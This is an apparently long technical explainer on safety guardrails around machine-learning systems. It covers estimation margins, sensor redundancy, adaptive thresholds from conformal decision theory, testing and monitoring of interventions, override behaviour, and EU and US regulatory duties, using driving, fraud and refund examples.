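A rule that depends only on the action gives the strongest guarantee, but it can't respond to circumstances. A flat speed limit works even if every camera fails, but it doesn't stop a car from tailgating. Some of the most important limits have to use estimates, because no instrument directly measures whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian. It makes sense to back these up with a cruder limit that needs no estimate. A speed cap, for example, limits how fast a car can be going if it misjudges a gap and crashes.

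A rule can also become less reliable even if its wording stays the same, for example when a carmaker replaces the rain sensor with an estimate from the camera image. The written rule should therefore name the source of each number it uses.

### A margin for estimation error

If engineers know how wrong an estimate can be, they can make the rule stricter by a matching amount. Let h be a safety measure that is zero or more when the system is within its limit, such as the actual gap minus the required gap. If h changes by at most L for each unit of error in the estimate, and the error is at most e, then

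true h ≥ estimated h − L × e.

The guardrail can therefore guarantee the limit by requiring an estimated h of at least L × e. In the driving example, each 1 m/s of error in the front car's speed changes the required gap by at most about 2.9 m. With errors of up to 3 m/s, the margin is 8.6 m. At a reading of 23 m/s, the guardrail now requires a gap of 64.2 + 8.6 = 72.8 m, slightly more than the 72.25 m the car really needs.

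*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds such a margin to the barrier condition, which tightens a limit gradually near the boundary. In the rain example, a car at 19 m/s could accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². If its speed reading may be wrong by 0.5 m/s, that limit drops to 0.25 m/s², the limit for a car at 19.5 m/s. For more complicated machines, the margin also grows with the size of the action, because an error in the measured state makes the action's effect less certain.

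In a simulated test, a Segway estimated its position and tilt from camera images. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the filter with the margin kept it inside. The largest error in the run with the margin was 0.201, just over the 0.2 that the filter assumed, so the proof didn't strictly cover that run.

A large margin can rule out every action. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often let the software relax the condition at a penalty, which keeps the machine running but removes the guarantee.

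The weak point is e, because engineers measure it on old data. If they found errors of at most 1 m/s in clear weather and rain raises them to 3, the margin is only 2.9 m and the approved gap is still 5.2 m too short. Dean and colleagues use an error bound of the form

cγ + σ / √n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the current state, and c and σ are constants. With 100 examples nearby, the second term is a tenth of σ. With four it is half of σ, and with none there is no bound at all. Drift tends to take a system into conditions with few examples, which is where it most needs the margin.

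Several groups have tried to learn the error bound from data. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained software to produce a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad, while one without them failed. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains the limitation of perception contracts, a related method that specifies how far a perception module's output may stray. Engineers can use a contract to prove that a car stays in its lane, but they can check only on sample data that the module obeys the contract.

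The guardrail can also invalidate its own error bound, because adding a margin changes how the machine behaves and leads it into states that were rare when engineers measured the errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deals with this by changing the controller in small steps and limiting how much the error can grow at each step. Measuring the error while the machine runs would be better, but *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) calls that an open challenge.

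Another approach has the perception model output its own uncertainty. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of the distance rule that uses a set of possible situations and the perception model's confidence that the true situation is in the set. If the car's action is safe in all of them, the probability that it is safe is at least as high as that confidence. At 99.9% confidence and ten readings a second, the true situation could still fall outside the set once every 100 seconds on average. Because the confidence is a model output, drift can make it too high.

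### Independent sources and shared causes

A second source can catch errors that a margin doesn't cover. If radar gives the front car's speed as 20 m/s and the camera gives 23 m/s, the guardrail can use the lower speed. The gap it enforces is then long enough if at least one of the readings isn't too high, but it also makes more false interventions.

The benefit depends on whether the sources fail independently. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Independence would also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Under the formulas in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), engineers need about 3 million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million. They need only about 3,700 such tests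 of each detector if the system has two independent detectors that must each fail less than once in 1,000.

But neural networks that do the same job tend to make mistakes on the same images. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights, and even the most diverse had an error correlation of nearly 0.60. At that correlation, both detectors in the example would miss the same pedestrian about once in 1,700, or 600 times as often as independent ones. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better, though still not well enough to treat them as independent. These were small academic image sets, so the correlation between a car's detectors may differ, but engineers shouldn't assume it is zero.

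Different kinds of sensor also share causes of error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a car's sensing systems are approximately independent, but acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes faults in the software and calibration used to combine the sensors' data. A delay can corrupt the data before the car merges them, and a calibration fault can shift the positions of detected objects while each sensor still appears to work normally. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), using sensors that work on different principles can minimise these shared causes of error but not eliminate them.

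In business systems, the shared cause is often a copied table or a common data feed. At Citigroup, missing market data disabled both the trader's own check and the soft limit on the basket. If a shop counts its offers in both the coupon service and the finance ledger, but the ledger copies its figures from the coupon service every night, the shop has only one independent count. Engineers can find these links by tracing each input back to its original record.

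### The out-of-distribution check in SMIRK

A system can also monitor the assumptions behind its guardrail and change its behaviour when one fails. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) sets two conditions for an assumption worth monitoring. The assumption must be sufficient for the safety proof, and its failure must make real danger likely, or the monitor will mostly raise false alarms. "The brakes can deliver 4 m/s²" is a good candidate. "The camera image resembles the training data" is weaker, because a model can misread a familiar image and an unfamiliar image may be harmless. Engineers often monitor it anyway, because software can check it without knowing the right answer.

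In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2023), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues measured how such an out-of-distribution check affects SMIRK, their emergency braking system, which runs in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the image by about 97% and tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learned to do this on the training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike them. In that case, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake.

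The purpose is to prevent "ghost braking" for harmless objects. Borg and colleagues reasoned that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can't counteract sudden braking. The table shows the results on images reserved for independent verification.

| Measure | Limit | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
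| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The check brought false detections below the limit and rejected all the cubes and pyramids that stood in for harmless objects. But it made SMIRK miss pedestrians nearly 18 times as often. Across all distances, the check added 2,762 missed images, and 2,546 of them showed a male construction worker. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected images of him because of his work clothes. SMIRK still met its requirement because the 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together. A separate limit for each type of pedestrian would make such a difference easier to notice.

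SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single unfamiliar image can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. In the main system test, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but these took place in clear daylight with one object on the road. The check is switched off for objects closer than 10 m, where the autoencoder couldn't reliably tell a cylinder from a person.

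An unfamiliar image is a reason to doubt the detector, but it doesn't determine which action is safe. SMIRK doesn't brake when an image is unfamiliar, which protects the driver from ghost braking but puts the construction worker at risk. Warning the driver and braking gently might be a better compromise, though Borg and colleagues didn't test it.

### Thresholds that go stale

A guardrail can also fail when its inputs are accurate but its threshold is out of date, a problem Sculley and colleagues call "fixed thresholds in dynamic systems". Suppose a shop blocks every order with a fraud score above 0.9. After retraining, the model scores a certain kind of fraudulent order at 0.85 instead of 0.93, so the shop accepts it, even if the new model ranks orders by risk better overall. A provider's update to a rented model can have the same effect.

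Sculley and colleagues suggest learning thresholds from data that the model didn't train on. Before each release, the shop could score several thousand past orders with known outcomes and choose a threshold that would have kept fraud below an agreed rate. This works well for model updates but less well when the world changes, because past orders contain no examples of a new kind of fraud.

### Conformal decision theory

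Software can instead adjust the threshold continuously, using the results of its own decisions. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, showed how to do this with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the accuracy of the model or the pattern of the data. After each decision, the software updates a control variable λ:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t).

A higher λ makes decisions less cautious. The loss ℓ_t, between 0 and 1, measures how badly decision t turned out. The target for the average loss is ε, and η sets the step size.

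In the shop, λ could be the fraud score at which it blocks an order. The loss is 1 if it accepts a fraudulent order and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1% and η = 0.05, λ rises by 0.0005 after each decision without a loss and falls by 0.0495 after each accepted fraud. One accepted fraud therefore offsets 99 decisions without a loss.

The theorem requires a safe setting, λ_safe. If λ stays at or below it for m decisions in a row, their average loss must be no higher than the target. (A robot may need several steps to move away from a person, so m can be more than 1.) As long as λ doesn't start too far below the safe setting, the average loss over the first t decisions, for t ≥ m, is at most

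ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + m) / t.

The proof starts by adding up all the updates, which gives

average loss = ε + (λ_1 − λ_{t+1}) / (ηt).

The average loss can be far above the target only if λ has fallen a long way. But when λ stays below the safe setting, λ_safe, for m decisions, the average loss over those decisions is no higher than the target, so λ ends the stretch no lower than it began. λ therefore never falls more than mη below λ_safe, and substituting this lowest value gives the bound.

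For the shop, a λ of zero blocks every order, so λ_safe = 0 and m = 1. If λ starts at 0.9, the bound is 1% + 19/t. This allows up to 2.9% fraud over the first 1,000 orders and about 1.2% over the first 10,000. The guarantee doesn't limit lost sales, so the shop could meet it by blocking every order.

### An average is not a limit on each decision

Lekeufack and colleagues' robot experiment shows that a system can meet its target on average and still have dangerous moments. They simulated a robot crossing a crowded area in recorded video of pedestrians, and aimed to keep its average distance from the nearest person at 2 m or more. When λ was adjusted in large enough steps, the robot reached its goal without a collision and about 29% faster than one that used a standard method to avoid a range of predicted positions, but its closest approach was only 1.1 to 1.3 m. With smaller steps, λ changed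 too slowly and the robot collided with somebody, even though its average distance in that run was 3.3 m.

The method suits losses that add up. In a simulated factory, it adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt to keep a robot's failed grasps within 5%, and did about as well as a method that knew the true failure rates. In simulated trading, it kept yearly losses within a 25% limit, whether the predictions of share prices were good or bad. But a firm that can't survive a single large loss still needs a hard limit on each order.

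Later work keeps the same kind of guarantee. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines the theory with barrier functions for several machines that move around one another. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold at which a machine switches to a safe policy. This adjustment limits the average rate of unsafe actions, but a learned function classifies actions as safe or unsafe, so the real rate could be higher if that function drifts.

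The updates also need prompt feedback. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) places the theory among methods that learn decision rules "retroactively", and a retroactive correction can't begin until somebody knows the result. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that in a closely related method, the gap between the average loss and its target can be as large as

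B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T,

where B is the range of the scores, T is the number of decisions and d is the longest delay, counted in decisions. If the shop takes 1,000 orders a day and learns about fraud up to 30 days later, d is 30,000. Over a year, the delay term alone comes to 8.2 percentage points, which makes a 1% target almost meaningless.

Some feedback may also never arrive, because following up every case takes too many resources. Wang and Simeone have the software follow up a random selection of cases and give their results extra weight to make up for the missing ones. This can keep the long-run average on target, but it doesn't make the first results arrive sooner.

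### Which limits should adapt

A threshold should adapt if it is only an estimate of risk. The shop chose a fraud score of 0.9 because orders above it were usually fraudulent, and when that stops being true, the number should change. The same goes for a model's minimum confidence and for the error e in a safety margin.

A legal limit should stay fixed regardless of results. If a lender let software adjust the 36% ceiling on military loans according to its losses, the ceiling would rise as losses rose, which is when the law matters most. A budget cap shouldn't follow recent spending either, because a data fault that raises spending would then raise the cap too.

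Physical limits are harder to classify, because the braking a car can be relied on to achieve falls on a wet road. The requirement not to hit the car in front stays fixed, but the braking figure is an estimate that can change. It is safest to let software lower that figure automatically, but to require new evidence and a person's approval to raise it above the value engineers tested. A faulty sensor can then make the car too cautious, but can't make it follow more closely than the tested figure allows.

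An adaptive threshold can also have a fixed bound. If the shop sets a ceiling of 0.95 on λ, Lekeufack and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because the ceiling can only make λ lower, and so stricter, than the formula would. But the guarantee can fail if the shop also sets a floor of 0.5 to avoid turning away too many customers, because in a bad enough wave of fraud it couldn't become strict enough to bring the average back to 1%. When λ reaches 0.5, the guardrail should therefore alert a person who can decide whether to stop taking orders.

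## Testing a guardrail, running it and reading its interventions

A hard limit on actions should hold whatever the upstream model outputs, so testers can deliberately search for outputs that would break it. A guardrail fails if it lets even one action past a hard limit, whereas a model may pass its tests with a few per cent of its predictions wrong.

### Testing before release

The easiest tests try values just below, at and just above the threshold. For the €200 refund limit, these are €199.99, €200 and €200.01. The next tests try unexpected inputs, such as a negative amount or an empty field.

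One such value, NaN ("not a number"), gets through the simplified refund check shown earlier. Computers use NaN to represent the result of a meaningless calculation, such as zero divided by zero. In most programming languages, NaN is neither greater than nor less than any number. The check blocks only amounts that are too small or too large, so it allows the refund. To fix this, the code should allow a refund only if the amount is above zero and within every limit.

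Limits on totals need edge tests too. If the offer cap allows one more offer and a hundred requests arrive at once, exactly one should succeed.

Engineers then replay past decisions through the rule to find out how often it would have intervened and whether those interventions would have been correct. A replay with no wrong interventions can be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a weekly cap wouldn't have intervened in any normal week of the past year. A cap that wrongly intervenes in 5.6% of weeks, or about three a year, would still have a one in 20 chance of no wrong interventions in 52 weeks. Replay also can't show how customers or other drivers would have reacted to a different action.

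Next, engineers deliberately corrupt the guardrail's inputs. The table uses the rule that a car may travel at no more than 20 m/s when rain exceeds 5 mm/h. The car's true speed is 23 m/s and the true rainfall is 8 mm/h, so the car should slow down.

| Fault | What the guardrail receives | Result without further checks | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | A speed stuck at 18 m/s | The car keeps its speed | Compare with a second speed sensor |
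| Missing | No rain reading | Depends on how the programmer handled the gap | Assume heavy rain |
| Rescaled | Rain in inches per hour, 0.31 | The limit never applies | Send the unit with every reading |
| Shifted | A speed 4 m/s too low | The car keeps its speed | Compare with a second speed sensor |

Rescaling can also make the car go too slowly. If the speed arrives in km/h, the car slows to 20 km/h, which is dangerous on a motorway.

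In the most revealing test, engineers replace the model with a program that outputs random values, then with one that always requests the worst action available, such as an offer for every customer or full acceleration towards a wall. Random values alone are not enough, because a car that speeds up and brakes at random rarely reaches its limit. A third program can make requests that stay just inside each rule. It might request €199 refunds on thousands of orders, which would show that the shop also needs a cap on the total. For physical machines, a search program can change the requests a little at a time and keep the changes that shrink the safety margin.

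The fallback needs a load test, because a shared fault can trigger it everywhere at once, as the power cut did at Waymo. Engineers switch every server or simulated vehicle to the fallback at the busiest hour, slow down the databases it uses, and record the slowest response. If a car needs an answer within 50 milliseconds, a fallback that usually takes 5 milliseconds but sometimes takes 200 milliseconds fails the test.

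Finally, the guardrail runs in shadow mode, where it checks live decisions and logs what it would have done but doesn't change anything. This exposes late data and outages that don't appear in tidy historical records. For limits on running totals, the software should keep a separate count of what the guardrail would have let through. Otherwise, if a shop with a cap of 10,000 offers in any 30 days sends 12,000, the extra 2,000 stay in the count for 30 days and the log overstates later interventions.

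Shadow mode can't show what happens after the guardrail really stops something, so the next step is to enforce the rule on a small share of decisions. At any stage, these results fail the test:

- An action passes a hard limit, under any model and any fault that the design is meant to withstand.
- A broken component lets actions through when the design requires them to stop.
- The fallback misses its deadline, even once.
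- False interventions exceed the rate that the rule's owner accepted beforehand.
- An intervention leaves no log entry.

A test run in which the guardrail never had to intervene doesn't count as a pass.

### Why most interventions can be wrong

Suppose a payment company makes one million decisions a day, and 100 of them break a limit. Its check stops 99% of those and wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest. Each day it therefore stops 99 decisions correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about 9% of its interventions are correct.

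In general, if a share p of decisions break the limit, the check catches a share c of those, and it wrongly stops a share f of the others, then

share of interventions that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

When breaches are rare, f has to be very small. For half of the interventions in this example to be right, the check could wrongly stop only about one good decision in 10,000. Reviewing the 1,099 interventions at three minutes each would take staff 55 hours a day, which is full-time work for about seven people.

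The share of interventions that are right also changes with drift. If breaches become ten times as common, the same check stops 990 decisions rightly and 999 wrongly, so about half of its interventions are right. People who learned while breaches were rare that the check is usually wrong will then underrate it when there are more breaches to stop.

A rule on an exactly known quantity doesn't have this problem. When software compares a €250 refund with a €200 limit, it reads the amount from the request it is about to carry out instead of estimating it. The rate of wrongful stops, f, is therefore zero, and every refund it stops is over the limit, however rare breaches are. The customer may still deserve the €250, in which case the shop should reconsider the limit or approve an exception.

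### Setting a threshold from the costs

When a check does have to estimate, its threshold should depend on what each kind of error costs. Let p now be the probability that a particular action breaks the limit, M the cost of missing a breach, and F the cost of stopping a good action. Stopping the action saves pM on average and costs (1 − p)F, so the guardrail should stop it if

p > F / (F + M).

If a fraudulent order costs a shop €180 and a wrongly blocked one costs it €20 in lost profit, the shop should block orders whose chance of fraud is above 20/(180 + 20), or 10%. A fraud score of 0.1 may not mean a 10% chance of fraud, so the shop first needs to check what share of past orders with that score turned out to be fraudulent.

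The payment company can compare thresholds by their total daily cost. In the table, each wrongful stop costs €5 of staff time.

| Threshold | Breaches caught | Wrongful stops | Cost if a miss costs €5,000 | Cost if a miss costs €500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95 | 200 | €26,000 | €3,500 |
| Medium | 99 | 1,000 | €10,000 | €5,500 |
| Strict | 100 | 10,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |

When misses do a lot of harm, the medium threshold is best even though 91% of its interventions are wrong. Moving from loose to medium catches four more breaches but adds 800 wrongful stops, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 200 times as much harm as a wrongful stop.

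To set a cap on a total, the shop starts from the loss it can bear before anyone reacts. It then replays past weeks to see how often that cap would have stopped normal business. If the cap would have done so in one normal week out of four, the shop could raise it but would lose some protection. Smaller discounts or a faster alert might solve the problem at less risk.

Comparing average costs is not a suitable way to set the threshold when the limit is a legal one or a loss could bankrupt the company. When software adjusts the threshold automatically, as in conformal decision theory, the company still has to choose the target.

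### Reading the intervention rate

Testing can't cover every situation, and Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring as a way to extend testing to the running system. The number of interventions is useful for monitoring because it is available immediately, while the shop's churn labels take a month. A sudden rise in interventions suggests that the model's requests have changed.

False interventions can hide that signal. If the payment company's interventions are independent of one another, the daily count normally varies by up to about three times its square root, which is about 100 for a count of 1,099. If real breaches double to 200 a day, the count rises only to 1,198, which is still within the normal range. With an exact rule, the count would rise from 100 to 200, far outside its normal variation of about 30. In practice, decisions often cluster, such as at weekends, so it is better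 to compare each day's count with the same day in earlier weeks.

A cap on a total gives no early signal, because it doesn't intervene until the total reaches the limit. The shop should therefore also track how many offers the model recommends and how much of the limit is left.

Leest and colleagues note that failures often affect only part of the data and don't show in overall figures. In SMIRK, most of the additional missed images showed one construction worker. Counting interventions separately by customer group, app version or type of road makes such patterns easier to find.

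A fall in interventions also needs an explanation, because the model may have improved or somebody may have disconnected the guardrail. To tell which, the software can send an hourly fake request that the guardrail must block, such as a million-euro refund on a dummy order. If the request gets through, the system raises an alarm and doesn't pay the refund.

### How a guardrail can hide a failing model

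A working guardrail keeps results acceptable even as the model behind it gets worse. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, 19 of the 30 practitioners relied on user feedback to discover that a model wasn't working properly, and 16 used monitoring tools. If a guardrail blocks every absurd refund, customers have nothing to report, so the most common source of warnings disappears.

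A model failure hidden by a guardrail still does damage. A check that misses 1% of breaches lets one through a day when the model produces 100 a day, but 100 through if the model deteriorates and produces 10,000. A report that counts only blocked actions would show this as a hundredfold increase in harm prevented. Errors within the limit also increase, and they don't appear in the record of interventions.

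The company should therefore measure the model's original requests as well as the final actions, and decide in advance how many interventions are too many. For example, if the guardrail changes more than 1% of actions for a week, the team might have to switch to the fallback until it has repaired the model. Otherwise the guardrail gradually takes over the system's routine decisions, which it wasn't designed to make.

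### How blocked actions bias the next model

Interventions also change the data available for retraining. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 orders from a new type of delivery address, and 300 of them (30%) are fraudulent. The guardrail blocks 250 of the fraudulent orders and 50 honest ones. The shop learns the outcome only for the 700 orders it accepted, and 50 of those (about 7%) are fraudulent.

Because the guardrail reduced fraud among those orders, a new model trained on them will estimate the risk at 7% instead of 30%. It will give later orders from such addresses lower scores, fewer of them will reach the blocking threshold, and fraud will rise. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops of this kind, in which a model's outputs influence its later data, among the causes of distribution shift.

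One remedy is to accept one in 20 of the blocked orders at random and count each one 20 times in training. About 15 orders would then represent all 300. About 12 or 13 of them would be fraudulent, so at €180 each the experiment would cost roughly €2,250. That may be a fair price for a shop, but a carmaker can't let through one in 20 dangerous manoeuvres, so it has to study them in simulation.

Training data should also record the model's request separately from the action taken. If a driving model requests +1.5 m/s² and the guardrail reduces it to +0.5, the smooth ride that follows is evidence about +0.5. If the log records only the request, the training data would wrongly pair the smooth ride with +1.5.

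### Warnings that people override

Soft limits depend on people taking warnings seriously. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions, and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts.

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, work similarly. A "smart" pump compares the programmed dose with a library of limits for each drug. A nurse can confirm a dose past a soft limit but has to reprogram the pump to get past a hard one. *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients* (Rothschild and colleagues, 2005) compared periods with the warnings switched on and off. The warnings didn't measurably reduce serious medication errors, partly because nurses often bypassed the drug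 library. Both studies are about twenty years old, so current rates may differ, but the Citigroup trader who dismissed a window of 711 warnings in 2022 shows that people still override warnings.

A high override rate can mean that people are careless or that most of the warnings are wrong. With the payment company's check, somebody who dismissed every warning without reading it would be right 91% of the time. To find out which explanation is correct, the company needs to review a random sample of overrides. If most were justified, it should change the threshold. If many were mistakes, it can require a written reason or a second person's approval.

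### Who may change a limit

The people who build a model have a reason to relax a guardrail that makes it look bad, so the decision to relax it should belong to whoever is accountable for any harm, such as the head of marketing for the offer cap. An engineer on duty should be able to tighten a limit or switch to the fallback at once, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a delay. Where stopping is dangerous, as in a car, this authority also needs limits. Loosening a limit should require written approval from the accountable person and, for a hard limit, from a second person too. Any temporary increase should expire automatically.

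The reviewer needs enough authority to refuse. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge" from experts who know enough to criticise a model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The same qualities suit a guardrail reviewer.

Engineers should store each rule like program code, with a version number, the reason for every change and the name of the person who approved it. They should rerun the tests after each change. The log entry for an intervention should include:

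- the time, the rule's version and the model's version
- the values the rule used and where each came from
- the action the model requested and the action the system took
- the name of anyone who overrode the guardrail, and why
- the eventual outcome, once somebody knows it

The version number helps prevent the common mistake of reading a change in the guardrail as a change in the model. For example, interventions may double on the day the company lowers a threshold even though the model hasn't changed.

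The owner should review the rule at least once a year, and also when the company replaces the model, changes the source of an input or enters a new market, or when the law changes. A hard limit that hasn't intervened for five years may still be useful, because it may be there to stop an error that happens once in ten years. The hourly fake request shows whether it still works.

### Legal duties in the European Union

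The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for credit assessment and employment decisions. Road vehicles come under separate rules. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust, which developers may achieve through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans" (text from the Future of Life Institute's website). A guardrail with a fallback would probably help a company comply, but the article doesn't require one. The article also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as in the fraud example.

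These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for credit and employment systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, and its stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

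A different part of the Act covers monitoring after release. Article 72, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026.

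Their practical effect still looks small. The article that defines high-risk systems is among those postponed. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for providers.

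Under the exemption, a lender that launches a credit model in mid-2027 can keep it outside these duties by leaving its design unchanged. But an unchanged model is the kind most likely to deteriorate as the lender's customers change.

### Guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance recommends that banks monitor models for changes in customers, products and markets, compare predictions with real outcomes, and keep records that help them track exceptions. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, the Federal Reserve suggests controls such as limits on the model's use, which could include an application guardrail.

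The guidance isn't binding, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of the law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance's definition of a model excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that don't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory, so it covers a fraud model but not a simple €200 refund limit. A bank could follow every recommendation on validating its models without ever testing the rule meant to limit their decisions.

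Generative AI and AI agents are also outside its scope, although the regulators expect a bank's general risk management to determine suitable controls for them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use such systems. A separate OCC framework (2026) sets out how bank examiners should evaluate what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in work such as lending, payments and fraud detection. It covers testing, performance monitoring, human control and auditable records.
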